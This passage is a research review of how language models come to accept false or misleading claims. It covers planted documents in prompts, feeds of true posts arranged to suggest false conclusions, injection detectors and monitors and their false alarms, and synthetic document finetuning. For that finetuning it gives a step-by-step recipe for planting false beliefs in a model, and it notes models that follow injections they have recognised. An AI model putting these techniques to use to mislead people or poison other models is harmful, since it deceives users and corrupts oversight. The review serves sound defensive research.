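| Information added to the prompt | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 0.0% | 15% | 50.0% |
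| Both | 0.0% | 5% | 31.7% |

Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the fewest documents. It rejected all ten about healthcare but accepted all ten about charities. Across all models, nearly every charity document was accepted, compared with 70 to 75 percent of those on finance and healthcare. Chen and colleagues' citation chains were also least successful on health and finance, where models probably have firmer prior answers than about a newly invented charity.

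The source warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that a statement about the source can strongly affect whether a model accepts a claim. But the two protections differed in content and wording, so the result doesn't establish that information about the source is generally more useful than information about the facts.

Advice to be sceptical had a smaller effect than specific evidence. Schlichtkrull tested Grok 3 with xAI's published instructions, which included a warning not to trust sources blindly. Grok relayed 91.7 percent of the documents under a generic prompt, 70.0 percent under xAI's instructions without the warning, and 65.0 percent under the full instructions. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the instructions.

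These percentages aren't quite adoption rates, because a model could answer yes if the document was relevant, without believing it, and the yes-or-no format gave it little chance to pass on the information with a caution. More importantly, Schlichtkrull put the refutation in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recognise that a claim needed checking, search for evidence or decide which evidence to trust. The experiment shows that most models use a correct refutation when given one, but not that they can find one themselves.

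Schlichtkrull proposes that agents should do this work in five steps: choose the claims worth checking, find evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe and explain the decision. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems verify only 60 to 65 percent of real-world claims correctly, and that attackers can also plant false material in the sources those systems consult. When a charity is newly invented, donors may also expect an agent to act before anyone has published reliable information about it.

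### What filters can detect

Many proposed defences examine the inserted text without looking for outside evidence. A likelihood filter measures how improbable a document is, using its average loss per token,

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and rejects it if the result is above a threshold. This can catch strings of unlikely tokens, but a false statement in ordinary English can easily pass. In Srey and colleagues' tests, false English statements were only somewhat less likely than true ones, so a threshold strict enough to reject most false statements would also reject many true ones. Most commands are written in ordinary language too, so a likelihood filter would miss them as well.

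Some attacks use improbable strings. Automated searches have found token sequences that look like nonsense to a person but make chat models produce harmful output. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) notes that some of these sequences also work on models other than the ones used to find them. Similar methods can make ranking models score irrelevant text too highly. Training a model to resist one kind of attack often doesn't protect it against others.

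The success of such strings shows that an attack does not have to be plausible. A meaningless string is unlikely as text, and it makes no claim that could fit with prior knowledge or appear supported. But these attacks mostly show that nonsense can change a model's behaviour or scores, which is different from making a model accept a specific false fact. In Zou and colleagues' RAG experiment, strings built to make the model give a chosen answer had almost no effect because the retriever never selected them.

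According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a command detector learns to separate clean inputs from injected ones, and may respond to typical attack wording, to anything that resembles an instruction, or to signs inside the model that it has recognised an attack. None of these cues shows whether the attack has succeeded. In the Wharton tests, models resisted injections without mentioning them, while Khodayari and colleagues recorded six cases of a model identifying an injection and following it anyway. Ordinary typos can also disrupt the signal used by detectors that read a model's internal activity, according to *Voluntary Servitude* (2026).

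Detecting injected commands doesn't stop false claims that contain no command. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes DataSentinel, a detector that gives a model a test instruction and flags any input that stops the model from following it. A false claim with no command doesn't interfere with the test instruction, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it. The same paper describes spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. This cut the success of injected commands from over 50 percent to below 2 percent. But a user who asks for a summary wants the model to use the marked text as information, so the model can still repeat a false claim from it.

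Limiting what an agent can do also blocks only some attacks. In AgentDojo, having the agent choose its tools before reading any outside text reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. An agent that had chosen only tools for reading email couldn't then send email for an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues note that even stricter isolation would fail if the attacker only wanted to change a result, such as which hotel the agent recommends. A false review could change that recommendation without containing a command.

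Only a comparison with other information can show that a fluent, relevant statement is false. Even then, a fact-checker usually tests what a page states, so it may miss a false conclusion that readers draw from true statements unless it also checks the connections they infer.

### How often good information is blocked

Schlichtkrull tested no true documents, so the fall from 88 to 5 percent could reflect better judgement or a general reluctance to pass on anything that comes with criticism. The defence tested on MISBELIEF was not tested on true material either. A model that rejects four in ten false charity appeals would, without other information, also reject four in ten genuine appeals with the same wording.

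A useful test would measure both rates. Let $f$ be the share of documents that are planted, $\beta$ the share of planted documents that a defence blocks, and $\alpha$ the share of honest ones it blocks. The honest share of everything it blocks is then

$$\frac{\alpha(1-f)}{\alpha(1-f)+\beta f}.$$

When planted documents are rare, a defence that blocks most of them and only a small share of honest documents can still block more honest documents than planted ones. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents are planted, and that a defence blocks 95 percent of the planted documents and 10 percent of the honest ones. It blocks 19 planted documents and 98 honest ones, so about 84 percent of what it blocks is honest.

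*Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends that researchers report attack success at a fixed rate of false alarms, because the features that make fake news credible also appear in real news. AgentDojo shows how false alarms can make an agent less useful, though it tested commands rather than false claims. Its detector scanned everything the agent's tools returned and stopped the agent if it found an injection. This reduced attack success to about 8 percent, but the detector also raised many false alarms. Under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completed without side effects fell from 50.0 to 21.1 percent. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, likewise describe most existing defences as either slow or prone to refusing too much.

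A version of Schlichtkrull's experiment that used true documents would need mistaken fact-checks as well as correct ones. If a fact-checker wrongly called a genuine charity fake, the model would probably reject the charity for the same reason it rejects a fake one. Becker and colleagues found that a general warning about unreliable context didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the passages were true, but that may not hold for a warning about a particular source, which is much more specific.

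Attackers can also write warnings. *Voluntary Servitude* cites a study by Li and colleagues (2026) in which a document about risks made a safety-trained model refuse a harmless question, and another by Paeng (2026) in which an instruction in one brand's document led some models to rank that brand lower. In Schlichtkrull's test, the source warnings were accurate and came from the researcher, but a competitor could publish a similarly worded warning about an honest company. A model that obeyed it would block true information because of a false claim.

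## Misleading a model with true statements

A person can create a false impression using only true statements. For example, a seller who is asked whether a car has engine trouble might reply that it passed its last inspection, which can be true even if the engine is failing. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, which they define in *Artful Paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information, and from lying by commission, which is saying something false. They found that paltering is common in negotiations. Other researchers have since tried it on language models.

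### True parts and unsupported conclusions

Suppose several posts describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers at an airport. Every post may be true, but together they don't establish that the airport has closed. A reader may conclude that it has closed anyway. The truth of each statement, the support that the statements jointly give to a conclusion, and the reader's acceptance of that conclusion are therefore separate matters. The airport example comes from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, which also puts the distinction in symbols. Let $E$ be a set of true statements and $h$ a conclusion, and let $E \models h$ mean that $h$ must be true if the statements in $E$ are. An attack succeeds if

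$$E \not\models h \quad\text{and the model accepts } h.$$

This definition doesn't require $h$ to be false. A false conclusion is always unsupported, because true statements can only establish true conclusions, but a true conclusion can be unsupported too. If the airport really did close, a model that concludes this from the posts about delays has reasoned badly without acquiring a false belief.

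Bayes' rule shows how selection makes true statements misleading. As an invented example, suppose that each report from the airport has a 60 percent chance of mentioning disruption if the airport has closed and a 40 percent chance if it hasn't, independently of the other reports. A reader who sees four reports of disruption and takes them for a random sample multiplies the odds of closure by $(0.6/0.4)^4 \approx 5.1$. But if someone picked those four from a pool of ten, the reader should compare the chances that the pool contained at least four:

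$$\frac{P(X \ge 4 \mid n=10,\ p=0.6)}{P(X \ge 4 \mid n=10,\ p=0.4)} \approx \frac{0.945}{0.618} \approx 1.5.$$

With 100 reports to choose from, the ratio is almost exactly 1, and the four true reports are worthless as evidence.

### Building a misleading feed

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of selection. Later that year they published the larger set of experiments that includes the airport example. Both papers use tweets about six news events from 2014 and 2015. Each test has a target, a rumour that the team wanted a model to accept. The team lists 1,090 targets and 4,950 tweets used as evidence, with between 112 and 1,814 tweets for each event.

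GPT-4.1-mini played the attacker in three roles. As the Writer, it chose tweets and wrote a narrative that made the target seem plausible without stating it as fact. As the Editor, it split the narrative into short posts and ordered them, for example by putting clarifying details after suggestive ones. As the Director, it compared each draft with the source tweets and scored how strongly it seemed to support the target. A draft needed 7 points out of 10 to pass, and the Writer and the Editor each had up to five rounds of revision. The finished posts went into a simulated social media feed under different account names.

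The model under test first read the feed without seeing the target, then reported what it took the main claim to be and how confident it was. After that, it saw the target and answered true or false. The team ran this five times per target.

One target conclusion was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo. According to Hu and colleagues, the attackers killed the journalists inside the building first. The Writer's draft placed Merabet outside the building, described a confrontation, mentioned the spread of the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed, and ended with reports of his death. The Editor turned this into seven posts that covered, in order, the start of the attack, Merabet's presence, the hashtag and his death. The feed also described him as the first to confront the attackers. No post gave the order in which people died. The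 model took the order of the posts as the order of the deaths and concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that Merabet was the first casualty. It reached the target conclusion in all five runs.

### How often models accepted the targets

Twelve of the 14 models accepted targets more than 65 percent of the time. The average rate was 74.4 percent for proprietary models and 70.3 percent for open-weight models. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, 91.5 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the test, had the lowest, 42.4 percent. In the GPT-4.1 family, the rate fell from 85.5 percent for the smallest model to 65.9 percent for the largest. The test included none of today's leading models, so the averages may overstate how easily those models would be misled.

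A model's acceptance of the target may also fall short of belief. *Lying with Truths* describes the final question as whether the model believed the target, while the later paper describes it as whether the feed supported the target. A model that rated the target as likely but unproven, given the feed, could reasonably have answered true to the second question. The confidence scores were for the model's earlier summary, so they don't show that it was sure of the rumour.

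The presentation of the evidence made a large difference. On the Charlie Hebdo targets, the full procedure had an acceptance rate of 77.0 percent, compared with 26.8 percent when a single prompt replaced it. The rate was 63.5 percent without the Director's revisions and 69.7 percent without the Editor's ordering. These versions also differed in their prompts and amount of computation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one technique. But every version drew on the same tweets, so the truth of the source material can't explain the differences. In the terms used earlier, the Director increased the target's apparent support without changing the facts.

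Further review did little to correct the errors. When the team took a majority vote of five runs, groups of models from the same family still accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of targets. A judge model that read the feed and all five reports accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent. All five reports were based on the same feed, so their agreement added no independent evidence, like the agreement among planted web pages in Chen and colleagues' false consensus. A stronger judge might have done better, since the team used DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small model that had accepted 76.8 percent of the targets when tested directly.

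Hu and colleagues also argue that reasoning makes models easier to mislead in this way. When they asked two small models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo feeds, acceptance rose by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points. Wan and colleagues saw a larger increase when Qwen-turbo reasoned about fabricated evidence. The increases Hu and colleagues found are small and come from one event, so they add little to Wan and colleagues' evidence, and the GPT-4.1 results suggest that more capable models can be harder to mislead.

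### How many of the rumours were false

The tweets come from PHEME, a dataset that professional journalists labelled. *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (2017) explains that the journalists used "rumour" for any relevant statement that was circulating without verification. A rumour could later turn out to be true or false, or remain unconfirmed, although in everyday use the word often means something false. *All-in-one* (2018) notes that true rumours are the largest of the three groups.

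Hu and colleagues used the true rumours as evidence and took their targets from the false and unverified ones. *ISBC* (2026), a paper on representing text, lists 393 false rumours and 571 unverified ones for five of the six events. The total, 964, matches the number of targets Hu and colleagues list for those events, so only about 41 percent of those targets were labelled "false". Even if all 126 targets from the sixth event were false, the overall share would be under 48 percent.

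Neither paper gives separate acceptance rates for false and unverified targets, so the headline results do not show how often a model came to accept something false. One target was that the suspect in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam. *Lying with Truths* marks this as untrue, but the gunman, Michael Zehaf-Bibeau, had converted years earlier, and the feed mentioned reports of a conversion. The judge model rejected the target, which the experiment counts as resisting the deception. The later paper repeats this example without the column that marked the targets as untrue.

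The main results probably also rest on far fewer than 1,090 distinct claims. The 964 targets match the raw number of tweets, and several tweets can repeat one rumour. For the event about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view, ten of the 14 acceptance rates are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 63.3, 66.7 and 70.0 percent. Six targets with five runs each would produce that pattern, while 126 targets would give 630 runs and much finer steps. The same arithmetic for the other events suggests a total of 158 targets, which is the number of rumours the team used in a later experiment after removing duplicates. If the main results come from those 158 rumours, the share that was false is unknown.

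A smaller experiment gives better evidence that true posts can lead to false conclusions. It used 223 feeds about 37 targets, and the team recorded how other information refuted each feed's target. For 185 of the feeds, the refutation was an explicit contradiction or a later correction. Six open-weight models accepted the target in 32.7 to 91.5 percent of the 223 feeds. The team had chosen feeds that had already misled another model, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an average attempt would work. But they show that feeds that mislead one model often mislead others.

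### Whether the posts were true

The case for paltering also depends on the posts being true, but PHEME's journalists didn't check all of the evidence for accuracy. In the five events that *ISBC* covers, 3,830 of the 4,838 evidence tweets, or 79 percent, were non-rumours, which have no true or false label. Like Hu and colleagues, other researchers have assumed that non-rumours are true. *MTLTS* (2021), for example, treats them all as verified. Most non-rumours may well be accurate, but the journalists had confirmed only about a fifth of the evidence as true.

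The models under test read posts that GPT-4.1-mini had written from the original tweets, not the tweets themselves. The same model, acting as Director, judged whether the posts were faithful to the tweets and scored how well they promoted the target, two tasks that could conflict. Neither paper reports that people checked the posts. A check would have been useful for the description of Merabet as the first to confront the attackers, which may be true only of the street outside if the attackers had already killed people inside the building.

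*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) added factual documents that argued for one side of a controversial issue to the collection used by a RAG system, and had human reviewers validate a sample of them. These documents made up an average of 18.9 percent of those on a topic. The answers of all four models shifted towards the favoured side, and shifted further as the share of one-sided documents grew. This shows that true documents can change a model's stance on contested questions, but not that they made it believe anything false. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes a related attack that needs no expertise. The attacker picks the existing passage that leans furthest to one side and has a model write ten variants that are different enough to get past duplicate filters.

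### What the models already knew

All six events happened long before these models were trained, so a model might have accepted a target because it remembered the rumour, or might have known enough to reject it. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, the model that wrote the feeds, about the targets without showing it a feed. It recognised the event 44.5 percent of the time and correctly judged whether the claim was true in 22.7 percent of the cases with a settled answer.

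The team then replaced the names of people, places and organisations with fictional ones. In one version they swapped the names in a finished feed, and in another they had GPT-4.1-mini write a new feed from anonymised tweets. The table gives the share of answers in which three small models called the target true. For the last column, the team put the real names back, so those feeds differ from the originals only in what GPT-4.1-mini wrote.

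| Model | No feed | Original feed | Original feed, fictional names | Feed written from anonymised tweets, real names restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 60.3% | 59.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 64.8% |

The models rarely accepted the targets from memory, so the feeds caused most of the acceptance. Changing the names hardly mattered, which suggests these models weren't relying on familiarity with the people. Writing the feed from anonymised tweets reduced acceptance by about 24 points, even with the real names restored. When GPT-4.1-mini recognised the events, it may have used its own knowledge of them to write more convincing posts, but the team didn't test this.

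### Valid evidence has the same effect

If misleading feeds changed a model's beliefs in a distinctive way, a system could detect them without checking any facts. Hu and colleagues looked for such a sign. They measured how far each post, read alone, moved the model towards accepting the target. If $m(X)$ is the log-odds of the answer "true" after the model reads $X$, the effect of post $p_i$ is

$$\delta_i = m(\{p_i\}) - m(\varnothing),$$

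where $\varnothing$ stands for no posts at all. They called the standard deviation of these effects across a feed its response dispersion. A feed with one very suggestive post and several neutral ones has a high dispersion.

In the experiment with 37 targets, dispersion was somewhat higher in misleading feeds than in ordinary reports. Removing the post with the largest effect changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5 percent of the feeds, on average across six models, compared with 4.8 percent for another post chosen at random. Adding that post to ordinary reports on the same event had no consistent effect. A post's influence therefore depended on the posts around it, which a filter that examines posts separately would not detect.

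News events don't come with a complete list of facts, so the team also built artificial worlds in which a program could check whether a claim was true and whether the posts supported it. Each world is a set of things linked by relations, such as one event happening before another. Two posts saying that A came before B and that B came before C together establish that A came before C, but posts saying only that A came before B and that C came before D don't establish whether A came before C.

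The same writing procedure produced feeds for supported and unsupported conclusions. Three models accepted the supported conclusions 96.3 to 100 percent of the time. Dispersion did not indicate which conclusions had support. A randomly chosen misleading feed had higher dispersion than a randomly chosen supported one 28, 41 and 51 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. A threshold set on short, plain statements would have flagged 81 to 100 percent of the supported feeds and a similar share of the misleading ones.

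This makes sense, because decisive evidence should also change a reader's mind more than the other posts do. A strong influence on belief is therefore not a sign of manipulation. The paper doesn't report how often the models accepted the unsupported conclusions in these artificial worlds, although that comparison would have shown directly whether they could tell the two kinds apart.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

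The team then built a monitor that uses GPT-4.1-mini to label each post by its relation to the target. A post "grounds" the target if it would establish the target by itself, and is "abductive" if it only makes the target more plausible. The other two labels are for posts that undermine the target and posts that have no bearing on it. To score how strongly the feed promotes the target, the monitor subtracts the number of undermining posts from the number of grounding and abductive posts. It divides the result by half the number of posts in the feed, rounded up, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the target. In a feed of seven posts, two abductive posts are enough if none of the others grounds or undermines the target. After an alarm, the model under test receives a warning that no post establishes the claim,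 and may answer "uncertain" as well as true or false.

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor with four open-weight models on feeds made by the same procedure from 158 rumours and 80 true claims. An answer was correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with the original names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on the anonymised ones.

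Much of that gain could come from a general reluctance to accept anything. If $a_R$ is the share of rumours that a model accepts and $a_N$ the share of true claims, accuracy is

$$\frac{158(1-a_R) + 80\,a_N}{238}.$$

A model that accepted nothing would score 66.4 percent. With the monitor, accuracy on the anonymised feeds was between 68.3 and 76.8 percent, and every model was less accurate on the feeds with the original names. A hypothetical model that accepts 75 percent of both true and false claims would score 41.8 percent. If a warning made it accept only 30 percent of both, its score would rise by about 15 points, although it would be no better at telling them apart. The paper doesn't give acceptance rates for the true claims separately, so the cause of the gain is unclear. The team also didn't test the "uncertain" option without the warning.

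The monitor also raised many false alarms. It flagged 91.1 percent of the feeds about rumours and only 4.4 percent of ordinary reports, but few ordinary reports promoted any target. The feeds for the 80 true claims are a harder test because they promoted their targets as strongly as the misleading feeds did. The monitor found a grounding post in 38.8 percent of them, leaving 49 that could trigger an alarm. The average score across all 80 was 0.889, so at most 17 can have scored below 0.5. The monitor must therefore have raised an alarm on at least 32 of the true claims (40 percent), and possibly on as many as 49 (61 percent).

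The monitor's design causes some of these alarms. It looks for a single post that establishes the target, so it treats a conclusion that follows from several posts together as unsupported. For example, two altitude readings from the same aircraft can establish that it descended quickly, though neither does so alone. To accept that conclusion, a monitor would have to confirm that both readings belong to one aircraft, find the time between them and calculate the rate of descent.

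### What checking each statement can achieve

*Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes honesty standards for AI systems, suggests judging a statement that makes several claims by evaluating each claim separately. A checker who did this with the sentences about Merabet might find nothing false. But under the proposal, evaluators begin by working out what claims a statement makes, and if they included the implied claim that Merabet died first, they could test it and reject it. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes methods for auditing AI systems, warns that a count of outright false statements would miss omissions and other ways of creating the same false impression.

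A single true statement can be enough to mislead a model. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tested agents that judge evidence, for example to decide which software flaws need repair. The attacker left the original evidence in place and added one truthful statement of a relation. Counting the best of ten attempts, this changed the conclusion in 54.9 percent of cases for proprietary models and 80.0 percent for open-weight ones. A single attempt would succeed less often, at rates of about 8 and 15 percent if the attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

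Checking each statement still limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who can't state the target or invent a witness to it has to find suitable facts and arrange them well, and a single prompt managed this only about a quarter of the time on the Charlie Hebdo targets. How much protection this gives is unknown, because neither paper by Hu and colleagues compares true posts with fabricated ones to see whether an attacker loses any influence by using only true ones. A test would need feeds of the same length about the same false targets, some with invented posts and some with only true ones, and both kinds of feed about true targets.

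## How false facts are learned from training documents

False documents in the training data change the model itself, so their effect lasts after training ends and can reach every user, whereas a misleading feed or a planted web page affects a model only while the text is in its input. Attackers have a reason to plant such documents, and so do safety researchers, who create false beliefs on purpose, for example to stop a model from recognising that it is taking a test. The researchers' work supplies much of the detailed evidence on how models learn false facts.

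### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Their usual method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training of a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One false claim in their experiments was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

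1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, reasons to accept the claim and some of its consequences.
2. Have a model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then think of specific documents of each type.
3. Have the model write those documents, then criticise and revise them.
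4. Put a short tag at the start of each document, which the model doesn't have to learn to predict, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.
5. Train an existing chat model to predict the text of all these documents, much as it learned from text in its original training.

The first step includes a description because a claim alone leaves too many details unspecified. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the documents would need to be consistent about whether a year still had the same length. For each claim, the team used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all, which cost about $80 to generate.

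The claims fell into four classes according to how strongly they conflict with what a model already knows.

| Class | Relation to existing knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Sounds reasonable but is wrong on inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before cutoff | Changes a recent event that the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
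| After cutoff | Concerns an event later than the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

### Three measures of belief depth

A model that repeats a planted sentence may have learned little beyond the sentence itself, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Researchers asked the model that had learned that cakes are baked at 450°F to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

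Robustness is whether the model still treats the claim as true under scrutiny. In one test, the prompt told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In a third, another model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

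The last measure is a probe, a simple classifier meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. If a planted claim produces the same kind of activity as ordinary facts, that is some evidence that the model treats the claim as a fact.

For the behavioural tests, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer agreed with the false claim or the true one. The team excluded ambiguous answers when calculating the rates.

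The study compared SDF with two alternatives. One changed particular weights to replace one fact with another and performed poorly throughout. The other was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written to make the false claim convincing. Prompted models used the claim in practical tasks about as readily as models trained on documents, but they often abandoned it when challenged.

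### Results for subtle and egregious claims

Claims planted with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), including subtle ones, usually held up well. The trained models usually failed to spot the planted falsehood in a text, and in debates they often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the documents. They also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

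Models held egregiously false claims less firmly. The model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when the team asked it to criticise a text containing it.

Egregious claims also needed more documents. Models typically began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, they gave mostly false answers to direct questions about subtle claims and recent events, while belief in egregious claims kept growing with more documents. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, a model trained on 40,000 different documents expressed the false belief in 80 percent of its answers to open-ended questions, compared with 50 percent when it was trained on 2,000 documents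 repeated many times.

No method of making the model reason for longer consistently reduced its belief in planted falsehoods. The team tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, using six planted claims and up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. None of these models is among today's strongest, and later models may be better trained to question their own beliefs.

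The probe results were more mixed. A probe trained on ordinary facts usually classed the planted claims as true and the correct versions as false, except for the most egregious claims. A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims planted in it. The team added 20 facts for which it had planted no documents, then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These probes recognised most of the false claims as false, including subtle ones, but missed all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

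The stricter probes mostly flagged claims that conflicted with the model's earlier knowledge. They missed the after-cutoff claims, which were just as false, so they do not appear to have detected falsehood itself. They may also have responded to style, because the generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did.

### What made the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues then varied the documents to see which features affected belief. They started with poor documents that contradicted the description of the false world, stated the claim vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Belief increased greatly when the documents were made consistent with the description, and also when they restated its content more directly, but making them look realistic had much less effect.

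The apparent credibility of the sources also mattered little. The team rewrote the documents to name well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and belief was about the same in all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have had nothing to do with authority.

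With the number of documents fixed, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how far the model applied the false claim to related subjects. A model trained only on paraphrases of a single text can repeat a false baking temperature, but it is less likely to use that temperature when it estimates a bakery's costs.

The original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. Even labeling the documents as false made little difference for most classes of claim, as discussed in the next section.

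The result was quite different when Wan and colleagues placed fabricated evidence in a model's input. Details such as dates and named news organisations accompanied a large rise in belief. Training may explain the difference, because a model in training only has to predict the next token, not decide whether to accept a document. If every document about cakes gives 450°F, predicting 450 reduces the loss regardless of whom the document quotes.

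A source's name could still matter if it helped the model predict what the document would claim. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that suggests models can learn during training to trust sources that look reliable. In the SDF documents, all the sources agreed, so their names did not help the model predict the temperature. A fairer test of credibility would use training documents in which reliable and unreliable sources disagreed.

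Of the three senses of plausibility, fit with prior knowledge is the one these results most clearly link to whether a model learns a false fact. Prestigious names, one form of apparent support, made little difference. Textual likelihood remains largely untested, because nearly all the documents were fluent prose and the team didn't separately vary how probable the text was.

Slocum and colleagues also measured fit directly by giving the model multiple-choice questions before training and recording the probability it assigned to the false answers. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation in most measures of later belief ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted belief much less well.

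This correlation doesn't establish that documents have a larger effect when their claim is plausible. Let $p_0$ be the probability the model gives a claim before training and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, and suppose that the documents add the same amount $s$ to the log-odds of every claim:

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + s.$$

If $s$ is 4, a claim that starts at 10 percent ends at about 86 percent, and one that starts at 0.1 percent ends at about 5 percent. Initial plausibility would then predict final belief very well, even though the documents had moved both claims equally far. The team compared initial plausibility with final belief, not with the change in belief. Some of the after-cutoff claims had a high score before any training. On this simple account, truth would have no effect of its own, and a true claim that started at 0.1 percent would also end at about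 5 percent.

### Following a claim and believing it

The prompted models that used a claim until someone challenged them seem to have followed it without believing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe, not just follow, any claim placed between two tags in its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't need a new round of training for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict documents about many different claims, with each document preceded by its claim in tags. They then tested the model on claims it hadn't seen in training.

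Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote just over 10,000 false claims for the project, divided among the same four classes. One egregious claim was that light travels more slowly than sound in air. One before-cutoff claim gave the wrong mass for the Higgs boson when physicists announced its discovery. After-cutoff claims can still differ in plausibility, although Sutradhar and Roger describe them as claims for which the model has no prior to overcome. One of them was that CERN had discovered a new fundamental force in March 2026, which is much harder to reconcile with existing knowledge than a country withdrawing an application.

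An answer counted as belief only if the model used the claim and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the untrained model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, so most of the increase came from the first 100. An appendix gives somewhat lower rates for answers that didn't cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that cited it.

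The model had learned to rely on the text between the tags because, in training, that text was a reliable guide to the document that followed. Here the apparent source of a claim does matter, because training made it useful for prediction.

The largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, had the widest gap between following claims and believing them. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it acted on about 90 percent of unseen claims, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time. Counting only whether it used a claim would have overstated how much it believed.

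Some answers did resemble belief. One prompt claimed that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a trained version of OLMo-2-7B had to respond to the fact that Apple's own history gives Cupertino in 1976. The model explained the conflict away with a corporate rebranding that never took place. But the scoring could also count an answer as belief too readily. In another example scored as belief, the prompt claimed that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015. The user asked how many years separated Python from the founding of Facebook "based on this account", and the model's reasoning also referred to "the given account". A model that didn't believe the claim could have given the same answer.

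To look for belief without relying on answers, Sutradhar and Roger used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. If $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, the tool multiplies it by a fitted matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates its effect on the final layer,

$$\tilde h_\ell = J_\ell h_\ell,$$

and then ranks the words that $\tilde h_\ell$ points towards. The team counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "incorrect", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read a claim in its prompt.

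| Model | Claim in the prompt | Words of falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | True | 0.007 |
| Untrained | False | 0.534 |
| Trained with SDF on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained with SDF on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged claims | False | 0.013 |

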